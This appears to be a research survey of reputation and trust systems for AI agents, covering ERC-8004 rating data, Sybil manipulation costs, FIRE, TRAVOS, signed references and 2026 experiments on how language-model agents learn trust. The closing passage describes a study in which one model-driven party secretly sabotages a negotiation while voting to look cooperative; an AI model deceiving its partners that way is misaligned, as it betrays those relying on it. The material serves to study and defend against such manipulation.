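Anyone can read Cairn's scores, but a reviewer needs an access key to submit ratings. A key can link ratings to the same account, but it can't establish that two accounts belong to different parties. Chard and colleagues describe Sybil attacks as a fundamental, unsolved threat.

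The formula limits the effect of each rating but not the total effect of one party. Ten invented customers with full-weight ratings would raise a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.82, only slightly below the 0.92 that the plain beta formula would give. Requiring more evidence doesn't help if the attacker can supply it. In the simulations, pooling worked only while most reviewers were honest, and an attacker with enough keys can become the majority.

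Cairn's score is also symmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense, since every client sees the same number and every reviewer counts equally. Its protection against false identities must therefore come from limiting who gets a key. Clients can read the explanations behind a score and favour reviewers they have reason to trust, but a language model can write convincing explanations for purchases that never happened.

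### AgentValve's limits on total losses

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest agents can lose to fakes in total, without trying to identify the fakes. Part of the motivation was how cheap it is to manipulate ratings in ERC-8004, the subject of the next section.

Each link in AgentValve's network has a capacity, the amount that one agent is prepared to trust another with. A client can pay a stranger only through one or more chains of links that together have enough unused capacity. The payment reserves capacity on every link it uses. That capacity becomes available again if the client is satisfied or gives neutral feedback, but a complaint uses it up permanently.

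Suppose honest agents have two links to a dishonest provider, each with a capacity of 10. The provider can create any number of fake identities and give the links between them capacities of 1,000, but payments to all of them together can put no more than 20 at risk at any time. The reservations prevent two fakes from using the same capacity at once, which closes the gap that Stannat and colleagues found in plain maximum flow. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network based on Ethereum transactions, and losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 fake identities.

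A malicious client might make false complaints to use up honest agents' capacity. But to enter the honest part of the network, it needs a link that it can create only by paying an honest provider and giving positive feedback. Each false complaint uses up some of that link's capacity. If a chain can have at most four links, every $1 the attacker has paid to honest providers lets it destroy at most $3 of capacity between honest agents.

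The first links come from TrustRoots, agents that the system assumes to be honest. A new provider can pay a TrustRoot for its first incoming link and then earn more links by satisfying clients. The TrustRoots serve a similar purpose to EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, and everyone relies on the designers to have chosen them well. A provider can also do good work until clients have extended it a large capacity and then cheat, although its gain can't exceed that capacity.

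AgentValve thus works without registered identities, but it needs a payment system and a small social graph. Authorising a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $50 job but more than the median payment in the x402 data, which was one cent.

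## ERC-8004: an open registry with almost free identities and ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, where any agent can register an identity and almost any account can rate it. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It defines an identity registry, a reputation registry and a validation registry, which would record independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

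ERC-8004 gives agents names, but an agent can replace its name for little more than gas, the fee for using the blockchain. Agents can pay each other through x402, but a rating doesn't have to refer to a payment, and nobody has to vouch for a newcomer. ERC-8004's record therefore shows what names and ratings achieve with few safeguards.

### How an agent registers and a client rates it

Registration takes up to three steps:

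1. The agent's owner calls the identity registry, a smart contract, which creates a token with the next free number. This number, together with the blockchain and the registry's address, identifies the agent.
2. The owner links the token to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it. The owner can also leave this link empty and fill it in later.
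3. The owner can attach a separate wallet for daily payments, so the agent need not hold the key that controls its identity.

An owner can sell the token, as people do with digital collectibles, and Singh points out that the buyer also gets its reputation. A cheat can therefore buy a good record as well as abandon a bad one.

To leave a rating, a client does the following:

1. It sends the reputation registry the agent's number and a value. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives the example of 99.77% uptime, which a client enters as 9977 with two decimal places.
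2. It can add two tags that describe what the value measures, and a link to a file with more details, such as proof of an x402 payment.
3. The contract checks that the sender is not the agent's owner or an authorised operator, and then records the rating. The client can revoke it later, and anyone can attach a reply.

The contract compares only addresses, so an owner can rate its own agent from a new wallet.

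Earlier drafts were stricter about ratings. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required each agent to authorise a client to rate it when accepting a task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contracts have neither rule. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from slandering an agent they had never hired, but an owner could still have authorised its own wallets to rate the agent.

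### What the registries contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registrations and ratings made up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
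| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The study's summary calls the services in the second row live endpoints, but its classification required only that a valid file declare an endpoint. The share of agents that worked may have been even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a registration file.

Many registrations came from a few sources. A single template, describing a trading agent, accounted for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. Some mass registration is innocent. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Because one source can register thousands of agents, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many parties are offering work.

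OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no feedback from clients by 9 June 2026, and that agents rarely rated each other. Commenters replied that many dealings happen outside the blockchain and leave no record on it. On Base, over half of the agents had ratings, but 41% of those rated had no registration file when the study ended, so a client could not have learned from the registry how to reach them.

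### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry stores ratings without calculating an official score. Its summary function averages the ratings from the reviewers and tags a client selects. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average must meet before a client can rely on it, and found that the ratings met none of them.

**Commensurability.** The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, but the registry accepts quality scores, response times and revenues in the same field. An agent with two quality ratings of 80 and a revenue report of 1,600 would have an average of 587. Using only ratings with the same tag does not always solve this. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, because some reviewers rated from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100.

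**Robustness.** A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score at will. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to change the average to τ. The n + 1 ratings must then add up to (n + 1)τ, so one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

is enough. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to 0, and the contract accepts values far more extreme than that.

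Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but still leave scores easy to move. The attacker could raise the average to τ with

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 70 needs eight to reach 90. In the data, the median agent on each chain needed only one, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Ruining a score can be just as easy, since one rating of 0 takes an agent with eight perfect ratings down to 88.9.

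**Groundedness.** Each rating must reflect real dealings with the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the chain, cited neither a payment nor a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment x402 uses in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The others may have used free services or paid from another wallet, but nothing in the record shows that they dealt with the agents they rated.

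**Economic soundness.** Faking a score must cost more than the attacker can gain by it. Moving an agent's score across a threshold of 90 cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base, the gas fee for one rating. Because the contract accepts extreme values, ruining a reputation costs no more than faking a good one.

Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of an attack. Past income is only a rough guide to what a cheat could steal, but an attack costs so little that a more precise estimate would hardly change the conclusion that it could be profitable.

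### How the study detected coordinated reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay for gas, and the first account to send it some is its first funder. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source. They also linked reviewers on different chains if their first funders had the same address.

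| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the rating activity is hard to explain except as coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents, including 6,295 in one day. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70.

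The purpose of the flagged ratings is less clear. On Ethereum, manipulation seems to have raised the scores of agents that a client might hire. Among agents with a declared service and ratings from both flagged and other reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On BSC, the flagged ratings had mostly lowered agents' scores, which does not look like self-promotion. An automated rating service could produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive.

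### How far false positives could change the result

Wallets that share a funder may still be controlled by different parties. People who withdraw from the same exchange can have the same first funder, as can users of a platform that pays for their first transactions. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. Tracing the funding back several steps makes such accidental links more likely. The study gives no false-positive rate, and Zhang and colleagues describe the flagged groups only as candidate campaigns.

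On Base, 669 ratings cited an x402 payment number that led to a real transaction, and in 668 cases the money had gone to the same escrow contract. The method flagged 92.6% of all ratings that claimed proof of payment, so it must have flagged about 600 of these 669. Some of those may have come from real customers. But the registry does not check claims of payment, so others may have come from owners who hired their own agents or reviewers who copied somebody else's payment number.

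The effect of errors on the last row of the table would depend on which reviewers were misjudged. If the 20 prolific reviewers on BSC were honest, the share of ratings from flagged reviewers would fall from 96.3% to about 22%. But those reviewers rated only 312 agents, so at least 71% of rated agents would still have no valid feedback, compared with 77.9% if the flags are correct.

Randomly scattered errors could matter more. Suppose that every agent on Base that lost all its ratings had four, which is close to the average there, and that each flag had a one-in-five chance of being wrong. All four flags would be correct for only 41% of these agents (0.8⁴), so the share of rated agents with no valid feedback would fall from 86.8% to about 36%.

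The method can also miss coordination, because an operator can fund each wallet from a different source. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low. The four conditions fail regardless of the exact percentages, because their failure follows from the contract's rules and the public ratings.

### Tying ratings to proof of a dealing

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as a settled payment. The contract would need to confirm that the reviewer paid the rated agent before leaving the rating. It should also accept each payment only once, or a reviewer could use one small purchase to support hundreds of ratings.

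Existing records make this difficult. The escrow contract belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system that clients use to hire agents. It pays agents at different addresses from the wallets they declare under ERC-8004, with no overlap in the study's data. Simply checking payments against declared wallets would therefore reject the 668 ratings that cited these payments, along with any fabricated ones. The escrow records each job's client and provider, so a rating could cite the job instead if agents also registered their payout addresses.

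Agents sometimes share a wallet, which makes it unclear which one a client paid. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer writes that when a regulated custodian holds a firm's money, the custodian's key signs both the payment and the rating. So the firm's agent builds up no history under its own name and may lose its record if the firm changes custodian.

Proof of payment also cannot rule out the fake buyers described in the previous section, whose money goes back to the agent's owner, minus fees. If an escrow service kept 5%, a fake review of a $1 job would cost about 5 cents. That is nearly 20 times the current cost on Base, but ten such reviews would still cost only 50 cents. Ramji and colleagues designed their payment-based score to resist this kind of fraud.

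Agents without a payment system could support each review with a job record signed by both sides. This would stop a reviewer from inventing a job with somebody else's agent. It would not stop an owner who controls both keys from inventing jobs between their own agents, and there would be no escrow fee to make that fraud more expensive.

### Who should filter the ratings

Ethereum's draft defends the registry by saying that its job is to make ratings public in a common format. The draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate reputations and leaves it to others to build systems that judge the reviewers. The summary function requires the client to list the reviewers to include. Singh adds that a single official score would invite manipulation and give too much power to whoever defined it.

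Some services filter the data. Quicknode's explorer (2026) counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 under approved tags. This removes revenue figures and extreme values, but not a fake customer's rating of 100. Xiong and colleagues say that the systems expected to judge reviewers do not yet exist.

The defence is reasonable for a client that already knows some reliable reviewers. A newcomer to the market knows none, and the registry cannot identify them, because any score needs a trusted starting point to resist false identities. A client that does know reliable reviewers may still find that none of them has rated the agent it wants to hire.

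Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to the standard itself:

- a common test for whether an agent is active, so that clients can ignore empty registrations
- a fixed unit and range for each tag
- a median or trimmed average in place of the plain average
- a limit on each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times
- a limit on the combined influence of wallets with the same funder, and a ban on ratings from wallets linked to the agent's owner
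- a cost that rises with a reviewer's influence, such as a stake that it forfeits if it loses a dispute

They have not built or tested these repairs. Fixed scales would largely solve the first problem. A median would help agents with many honest ratings, but an attacker could outvote four honest reviewers with five fake ones for about 1.4 cents on Base. Limits based on funding would make attacks harder, but customers of the same exchange would share one limit, and a careful attacker could use several exchanges. A stake would be a stronger deterrent, but it requires a payment system and somebody to decide which ratings are false.

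### Changes since May 2026

Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026, over three times the number in the three-chain study, although their count may cover more networks. By September, the official contracts were on more than twenty networks. Each network keeps separate records, so an agent with a bad reputation on one can start again on another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between their scores on the two networks.

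*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition, would link an agent's registrations on different networks to one non-transferable identity. The owner could not sell that identity but could still create a new agent and leave the old one unlinked.

ERC-8004 was still a draft in September, and its validation registry was not among the official contracts on the main networks. Singh reports that the developers withdrew the registry to rework it with specialists in trusted execution environments, hardware that can prove which code it ran. In the planned design, an agent submits a piece of work to a validator it chooses, which returns a result from 0 to 100. One team in the discussion thread has tried a request on a test network, using a process in which the loser of a dispute forfeits a deposit. For now, agents that need their work checked have to use separate providers.

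## References that an agent carries with it: FIRE and signed credentials

Ratings on ERC-8004 sit in a public registry, and each client has to separate the real ones from the fakes. An agent can also collect references from the partners it has worked for and show them to its next client, as people do when they apply for a job. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, made such references one of four sources of evidence in FIRE, a model that each agent runs for itself:

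- **Direct experience:** the client's own ratings of the agent.
- **Rules about roles:** beliefs that the client's owner writes in advance, for example that agents with the same owner are honest with each other.
- **Witness reports:** ratings from other agents. The client asks two acquaintances, who either send their ratings or each name two more agents to ask.
- **References:** ratings that the agent's past partners gave it and that it stores and presents itself.

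FIRE needs no payments, but it assumes that agents keep the same names. Its role rules and its search for witnesses can also draw on known relationships. References need neither a search nor a central record, because the agent carries them.

### How FIRE weighs ratings

Each rating v runs from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). Its weight w falls with age. In the simulations it halved every five rounds, so

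w = 0.5^(age / 5).

The trust value T from each source is the weighted average of its ratings:

T = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

FIRE also calculates how reliable that average is. If W is the total weight of the ratings and D is their average distance from T, weighted in the same way, then with the settings used in the simulations

reliability = (1 − 0.5^W) × (1 − D/2).

More ratings, newer ratings and closer agreement all raise it.

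Suppose a cleaner that the client has never met presents three references.

| Reference | Age (rounds) | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The weights add up to 1.75, and T is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 1.75 = 0.8. The average distance from T is about 0.11, so the reliability is 0.70 × 0.94, or 0.66.

FIRE combines the sources with another weighted average. Each source's weight is its reliability multiplied by a fixed coefficient, which was 2 for direct experience and for role rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. If the client now hires the cleaner and rates the job −0.5, that rating has a reliability of 0.5 and a weight of 1. The three references have a total weight of only 0.33, so the overall value drops from 0.8 to −0.18.

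### What references added in the simulations

Huynh and colleagues simulated 100 providers of one service. Ten were good, 40 were ordinary, 45 were bad, and five behaved at random. 500 consumers used each trust model. A consumer could choose only among nearby providers, and gained between −10 and 10 points from each job. Service quality fell with distance, so two consumers could have different experiences of the same provider. Consumers tried unknown providers often at first and less often later.

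Consumers without a trust model averaged about −1 point. By their tenth job, users of SPORAS, a central service that pools everyone's ratings, reached 3.6 points, and users of FIRE reached 5.5. After ten rounds, FIRE used about three ratings per judgement, while SPORAS used about 16. FIRE did better largely because it gave more weight to a consumer's own experience, which reflected the consumer's location.

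A separate test compared consumers that used direct experience and witnesses with consumers that also used references. The table shows their average points per job.

| Job | Experience and witnesses | With references added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5.02 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 5.92 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.89 |

Consumers with only their own experience needed more than 100 jobs to reach a reasonable level, and even then gained less than consumers with references gained after five jobs. A simulation with references ran about 15 times faster than one with witness searches. Nobody tested the role rules, which depend too much on the particular market.

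FIRE continued to work well as agents joined and left. With up to 2% of providers replaced each round, its users averaged about 6 points. Replacing up to 5% of consumers each round lowered their results slightly, because new consumers had no experience and witnesses were leaving. Of the individual changes, the most harmful was giving each provider a 2% chance per round of switching to a completely different level of quality, which cut the average to about 4. When all the changes happened together, FIRE users still earned between 4 and 5 points, while SPORAS users did no better than consumers without a trust model.

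These tests covered FIRE as a whole. Huynh and colleagues measured the contribution of references only in a fixed population, so it is a reasonable inference that references also help when agents come and go. A new consumer can read a provider's references at once, but a new provider has none to show, and FIRE then cannot produce a trust value for it unless a role rule applies. The suggested remedy is to join an organisation that vouches for its members, which brings back a registered identity or a known relationship.

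### Agents show only their good references

An agent chooses which references to present and will leave out the bad ones. Suppose a cleaner's ratings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so its true average is 0. The best three of ten ratings will average about 0.64, and the best three of a hundred about 0.96. A mediocre agent can look better by having done more jobs.

FIRE allows for this by giving references a low coefficient, 0.5, so that other evidence can outweigh them. But the coefficient cancels out when references are the only evidence, which is when they matter most. The cleaner in the example scored 0.8 on its references alone, and would have scored 0.8 with any other coefficient. FIRE does report a low overall reliability in that case, about 0.06, but the simulated consumers compared only trust values.

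Being able to choose which references to show also makes whitewashing unnecessary. An agent with only bad ratings can keep its name, present no references and look like a newcomer. References can make an agent look more trustworthy than a newcomer but never less, so a client that relies on them still has to treat newcomers with suspicion.

Referees may also be too generous. A referee reveals its opinion to the agent it rates, and Huynh and colleagues note that the agent might retaliate against a bad rating. They did not address this problem and assumed that everyone reported honestly, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. Huynh's doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), finished later that year, added a measure of each reporter's credibility. This measure treats a report as inaccurate when it differs from the service the client then receives, whether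 the reporter lied or had a different experience.

### Learning which witnesses to believe

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) is a model built around the same comparison. It uses the beta formula from the first section, but before counting a witness's report, it checks how things turned out when that witness said something similar in the past.

Suppose a witness reports 18 good jobs and two bad ones, a score of 0.86. TRAVOS divides scores into five equal ranges, and this one falls between 0.8 and 1. The client looks up every earlier occasion when the witness's report fell in that range and the client then dealt with the agent in question. From the good and bad outcomes it draws a beta curve, and the share of the curve between 0.8 and 1 is the estimated probability ρ that the report is accurate. TRAVOS then moves the report's average and its spread towards those of a client with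 no information:

adjusted value = uninformed value + ρ × (reported value − uninformed value).

The table shows how much the report counts for with different witnesses.

| Outcomes after the witness's similar reports | ρ | 18 good and 2 bad count as |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.8 good, 0.3 bad |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.68 | 5.3 good, 1.1 bad |
| 3 good, 7 bad | 0.0002 | almost nothing |

This caution towards unknown witnesses gives some protection against invented ones. Ten new identities that all made this report would raise a stranger's score from 0.5 to 0.68, whereas the plain beta formula would give 0.90. An attacker could still build a witness's credibility with accurate reports about other agents and then use that witness to recommend a cheat, as the spies do in the EigenTrust simulations.

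Teacy and colleagues had consumers estimate the reliability of 101 providers with the help of 20 witnesses. They compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of what they had seen. In groups that included liars, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the other system throughout, and only TRAVOS improved with experience. Both systems did better than guessing 0.5 for every provider (an average error of about 0.25) when half the witnesses lied, but worse when all of them did, though TRAVOS's estimates were less far off.

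When half of the witnesses lied and the consumer had dealt with each only ten times, using their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than relying on its own experience alone. This did not happen with 20 dealings per witness. TRAVOS also keeps the beta formula's assumption that an agent's success rate stays the same.

The same method could correct for selective references. If agents regularly performed worse than a referee's praise suggested, the client would learn to discount that praise, even if the referee was honest and the agents had merely hidden their bad ratings. But the client needs a history with the referee, and in an open system most references will come from strangers.

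### Judging newcomers by the agents they resemble

A client with no experience, witnesses or references for an agent may still know similar agents. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) extended an approach the three had introduced in 2010. The client learns from its past dealings how agents' visible features relate to their performance, then applies this stereotype to newcomers. Agents can also share stereotypes. Burnett and colleagues found that the approach complemented existing trust models, allowed more confident judgements when other evidence was scarce, and helped agents detect unwanted bias in the opinions they received.

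One way to use a stereotype is to replace the beta formula's starting score of 0.5 with the predicted success rate, a. After r good jobs and s bad ones, the score is

(r + 2a) / (r + s + 2).

The prediction matters less as real evidence builds up. It could be quite informative for agents that run on language models, since the models in *CoopEval* differed widely in how often they cooperated.

Judging newcomers by their group can also be unfair. The client from the first section needs a score above 0.8. A newcomer whose group has a success rate of 0.8 reaches that after one good job, and a newcomer with no stereotype after four. An equally honest newcomer from a group with a rate of 0.2 needs seven. It may never get the chance to do them, because clients that avoid it, like the strict clients in Cairn's simulations, gather no evidence about it.

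A dishonest agent that takes a new name can exploit stereotypes by copying the description, advertised skills and writing style of a well-regarded group. Other agents then trust it more than they would an ordinary newcomer, and its cheating damages the reputation of the group's honest members. Verified features, such as an agent's owner, are harder to copy, but they depend on a registered identity.

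### What a signature proves

References pass through the hands of the agent they describe, so FIRE assumes that each carries a digital signature. The past client has to sign it, because a reference signed by the cleaner is only the cleaner's own claim. It should state the cleaner's public key, the job, the date and the rating. A new client then makes three checks:

1. It verifies the signature with the past client's public key, which shows that nobody has altered the text.
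2. It asks the cleaner to sign a fresh random message with the key named in the reference. Otherwise, the cleaner could present a reference that belongs to another agent.
3. It decides whether it has any reason to believe the past client.

Cryptography settles only the first two. A cleaner can invent customers, create a key for each and sign their references itself, and all the references will pass the cryptographic checks.

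Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows why references from unknown signers are worthless. A reference multiplies the odds that a cleaner is honest by the probability that an honest cleaner would have it, divided by the probability that a dishonest one would. Suppose a known client gives good references to 90% of honest cleaners and 10% of dishonest ones. The ratio is 9, so a good reference raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 90%. If the signer is unknown, a dishonest cleaner can produce the reference as easily as an honest one. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 50% however many such references the cleaner has.

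The new client can recognise a signer if it has dealt with that signer before, if a trusted partner vouches for the signer, or if an authority has registered it. A signed reference can therefore only extend existing trust, so it needs a trusted starting point, just as scores computed from everyone's reports do. A known signer might still sell a false reference, so it also needs a reputation that it could lose by lying.

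### Privacy and observable histories

Carried references can also reveal less than a public record. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, studied what outsiders learn from the pattern of messages between agents, even when encryption hides the contents. In traffic from working AI agents, an observer that saw only addresses, timing, message sizes and direction identified which of nine kinds of task was under way 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. It could often do so early enough to act before the task was complete, for example by making a competing purchase. Its accuracy fell to 18% on sequences of steps it had not seen before.

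Privacy of this kind seems to conflict with reputation, which needs a history that others can see. Dangol argues that the conflict affects only one of three designs:

| Design | Where the evidence comes from | Conflict with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Global observer | A registry or ledger that watches everyone's dealings | Yes, because the record itself exposes who deals with whom |
| Credentials | Signed statements that the agent chooses to show | No, if they hide the partners' names |
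| Pairs | Two agents' own repeated dealings | No, because nobody else needs to see them |

A suitable credential could let a cleaner prove that a verifier had confirmed it completed 200 jobs at a certain quality, without revealing whom it worked for. In the pairwise design, which resembles BitTorrent, the two agents must still recognise each other, but they can do that inside the encrypted messages and use a new address each time.

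Dangol argues from the designs and did not build or test a reputation system of either private type. Credentials that hide the partners' names also make the signer's role harder. The new client can no longer judge the past clients itself, so it relies on the verifier to have checked that they were real and independent of the cleaner. The verifier must also count the failed jobs, or the cleaner could hide them as easily as bad references.

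Signed references also conflict with one of Dangol's privacy requirements, that a dealing should leave no transferable proof of who took part. A client that signs a reference creates such a proof, and the cleaner can keep it even if it normally shows only a summary. A verifier that certifies jobs for thousands of agents learns much of what a public ledger would reveal. Using many independent verifiers would limit what each one sees, but a client would then be less likely to recognise the one that signed.

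## Two experiments in which language models learn whom to trust

FIRE and TRAVOS use fixed formulas to calculate trust from past outcomes. An agent that runs on a language model can also review its past dealings and form its own opinion of a partner. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well models do this and whether they act on what they learn. In both, the agents met the same partners repeatedly under fixed names, they could not pay each other, and nobody vouched for anyone.

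### A game in which checking costs a coin

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by what agents do when checking a partner is expensive. Four agents, A to D, must assemble a four-part password. Each has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part. For the other parts, an agent sees only which teammates have endorsed an answer, and not the answer itself. Every agent starts each game with four coins, and in each round it can do one of three things:

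- pass
- pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently
- volunteer a complete password

A correct password frees every agent still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score, and the others score nothing.

A, B and C ran on the model under test. D was a simple program that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Nobody told the other agents when D was wrong. They could suspect it only when a check gave a different answer from D's, or when a volunteer died.

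A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to rely on D without checking. Suppose an agent has four coins, is sure of the other three parts, and thinks D is wrong with probability q. It can expect 4(1 − q) coins if it volunteers at once, and ends up with 3 if it checks D first. Skipping the check is therefore better when q is below 1/4. An agent that used the beta formula would stop checking after D had been correct in three games, which gives D a score of 0.8. If D had failed in its first game, it would then need to be correct in six.

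Some models check more than others whatever their partners do. Chen therefore compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games, and measured trust by how much less the model checked than that version did. The table shows the average number of checks per game by A, B and C together.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
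| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable D, the four more capable models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

Most of the fall in checking came from A, B and C checking each other less, and they were copies of one model doing simple sums. Fewer checks on D account for roughly 6% of GPT-5.1's total reduction and 29% of Opus's. D's puzzle was always the fourth, and models tended to check the first two puzzles first. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at D, or about 0.2 per game. The measure therefore reflects trust in a team that works well more than trust in one partner.

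### How the models responded to failures

After D failed once in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 still checked less than they did without memory, but more than when D was always right. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to its no-memory level. Sonnet's total did not change.

The models also differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 now aimed 48% of its checks at D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 28%, up from 3% without memory. Opus and Sonnet kept checking teammates that had made no mistakes, and D's share of their checks stayed at about 25%, the share it would get if they spread their checks evenly over the four puzzles.

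This difference largely disappeared when D failed in both of the first two games. D's share of the checks then rose to 53% for Opus and 57% for Sonnet, compared with 37% and 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. Clustering the failures changed whom these models checked but barely changed the total number of checks.

An agent that only counted successes and failures would not behave this way. After eleven games with two failures, the beta formula gives D a score of 0.77 regardless of when the failures occurred. A version that forgets old outcomes would give D a lower score for failures in games 1 and 5 than for two in a row, because the second failure is more recent. Chen suggests that the models compress their experience into a story, and that two failures in a row fit more easily into a story about an unreliable partner. Part of Opus's difference may have a simpler cause, because the average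 for the spread-out failures includes three games in which D had failed only once.

In another schedule, D was right for three games and then wrong in games 4 and 5. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when D had failed in the first two games. The good start seems to have made later failures matter less to how often Opus checked D. The other two models checked D more when the failures came later, with GPT-5.1 at 92% compared with 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43% compared with 21%. Chen's explanation is that a failure lowers these two models' trust for longer when it breaks an established record. The failures were also three games more recent, which could have the same effect.

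Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times with each schedule of failures, and treats the differences between models as descriptive.

### What too much checking cost

The table shows the average coins per agent per game. The last column gives the share of deaths that happened because nobody volunteered, across all the schedules in which D failed.

| Model | D always right | D wrong in games 1 and 2 | D wrong in games 4 and 5 | Deaths from indecision |
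|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 2.47 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.40 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.44 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 1.92 | 2.57 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 99% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash agents almost never died from a wrong password, but they checked so much and volunteered so rarely that only 44% survived when D sometimes failed, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly the best model when D was reliable, but nearly the worst after two early failures. Sonnet lost less in bad conditions, though it also earned less in good ones.

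The ranking depends on the game's payoffs. A volunteer that relied on a wrong answer lost at most four coins. If escaping were worth another 40 coins, the earlier calculation would compare 44(1 − q) with 43, and checking would be the better choice whenever q was above about 2%. The stakes for a client handing over medical records are closer to that, and a model that checked as little as GPT-5.1 did could be dangerous there.

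### A negotiation with a hidden saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that cannot check each other. Five parties, including a delivery company and a city transport department, negotiate five issues in a project, each with four options. Every party has private scores for the options and a private minimum, below which it prefers no deal. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and the others vote on it. A deal passes if at least four of the five parties accept it. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, each party gets only its minimum.

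One party's secret goal is for the talks to fail. It pretends to have ordinary interests, and is told in its instructions that it can look cooperative by voting with the majority whenever its vote would not change the result.

Each game has 1,024 possible deals, and 7 to 10 of them satisfy all four honest parties. The honest parties can pass any of these without the saboteur's support, but only if none of the four votes no, because a deal fails if two parties reject it.

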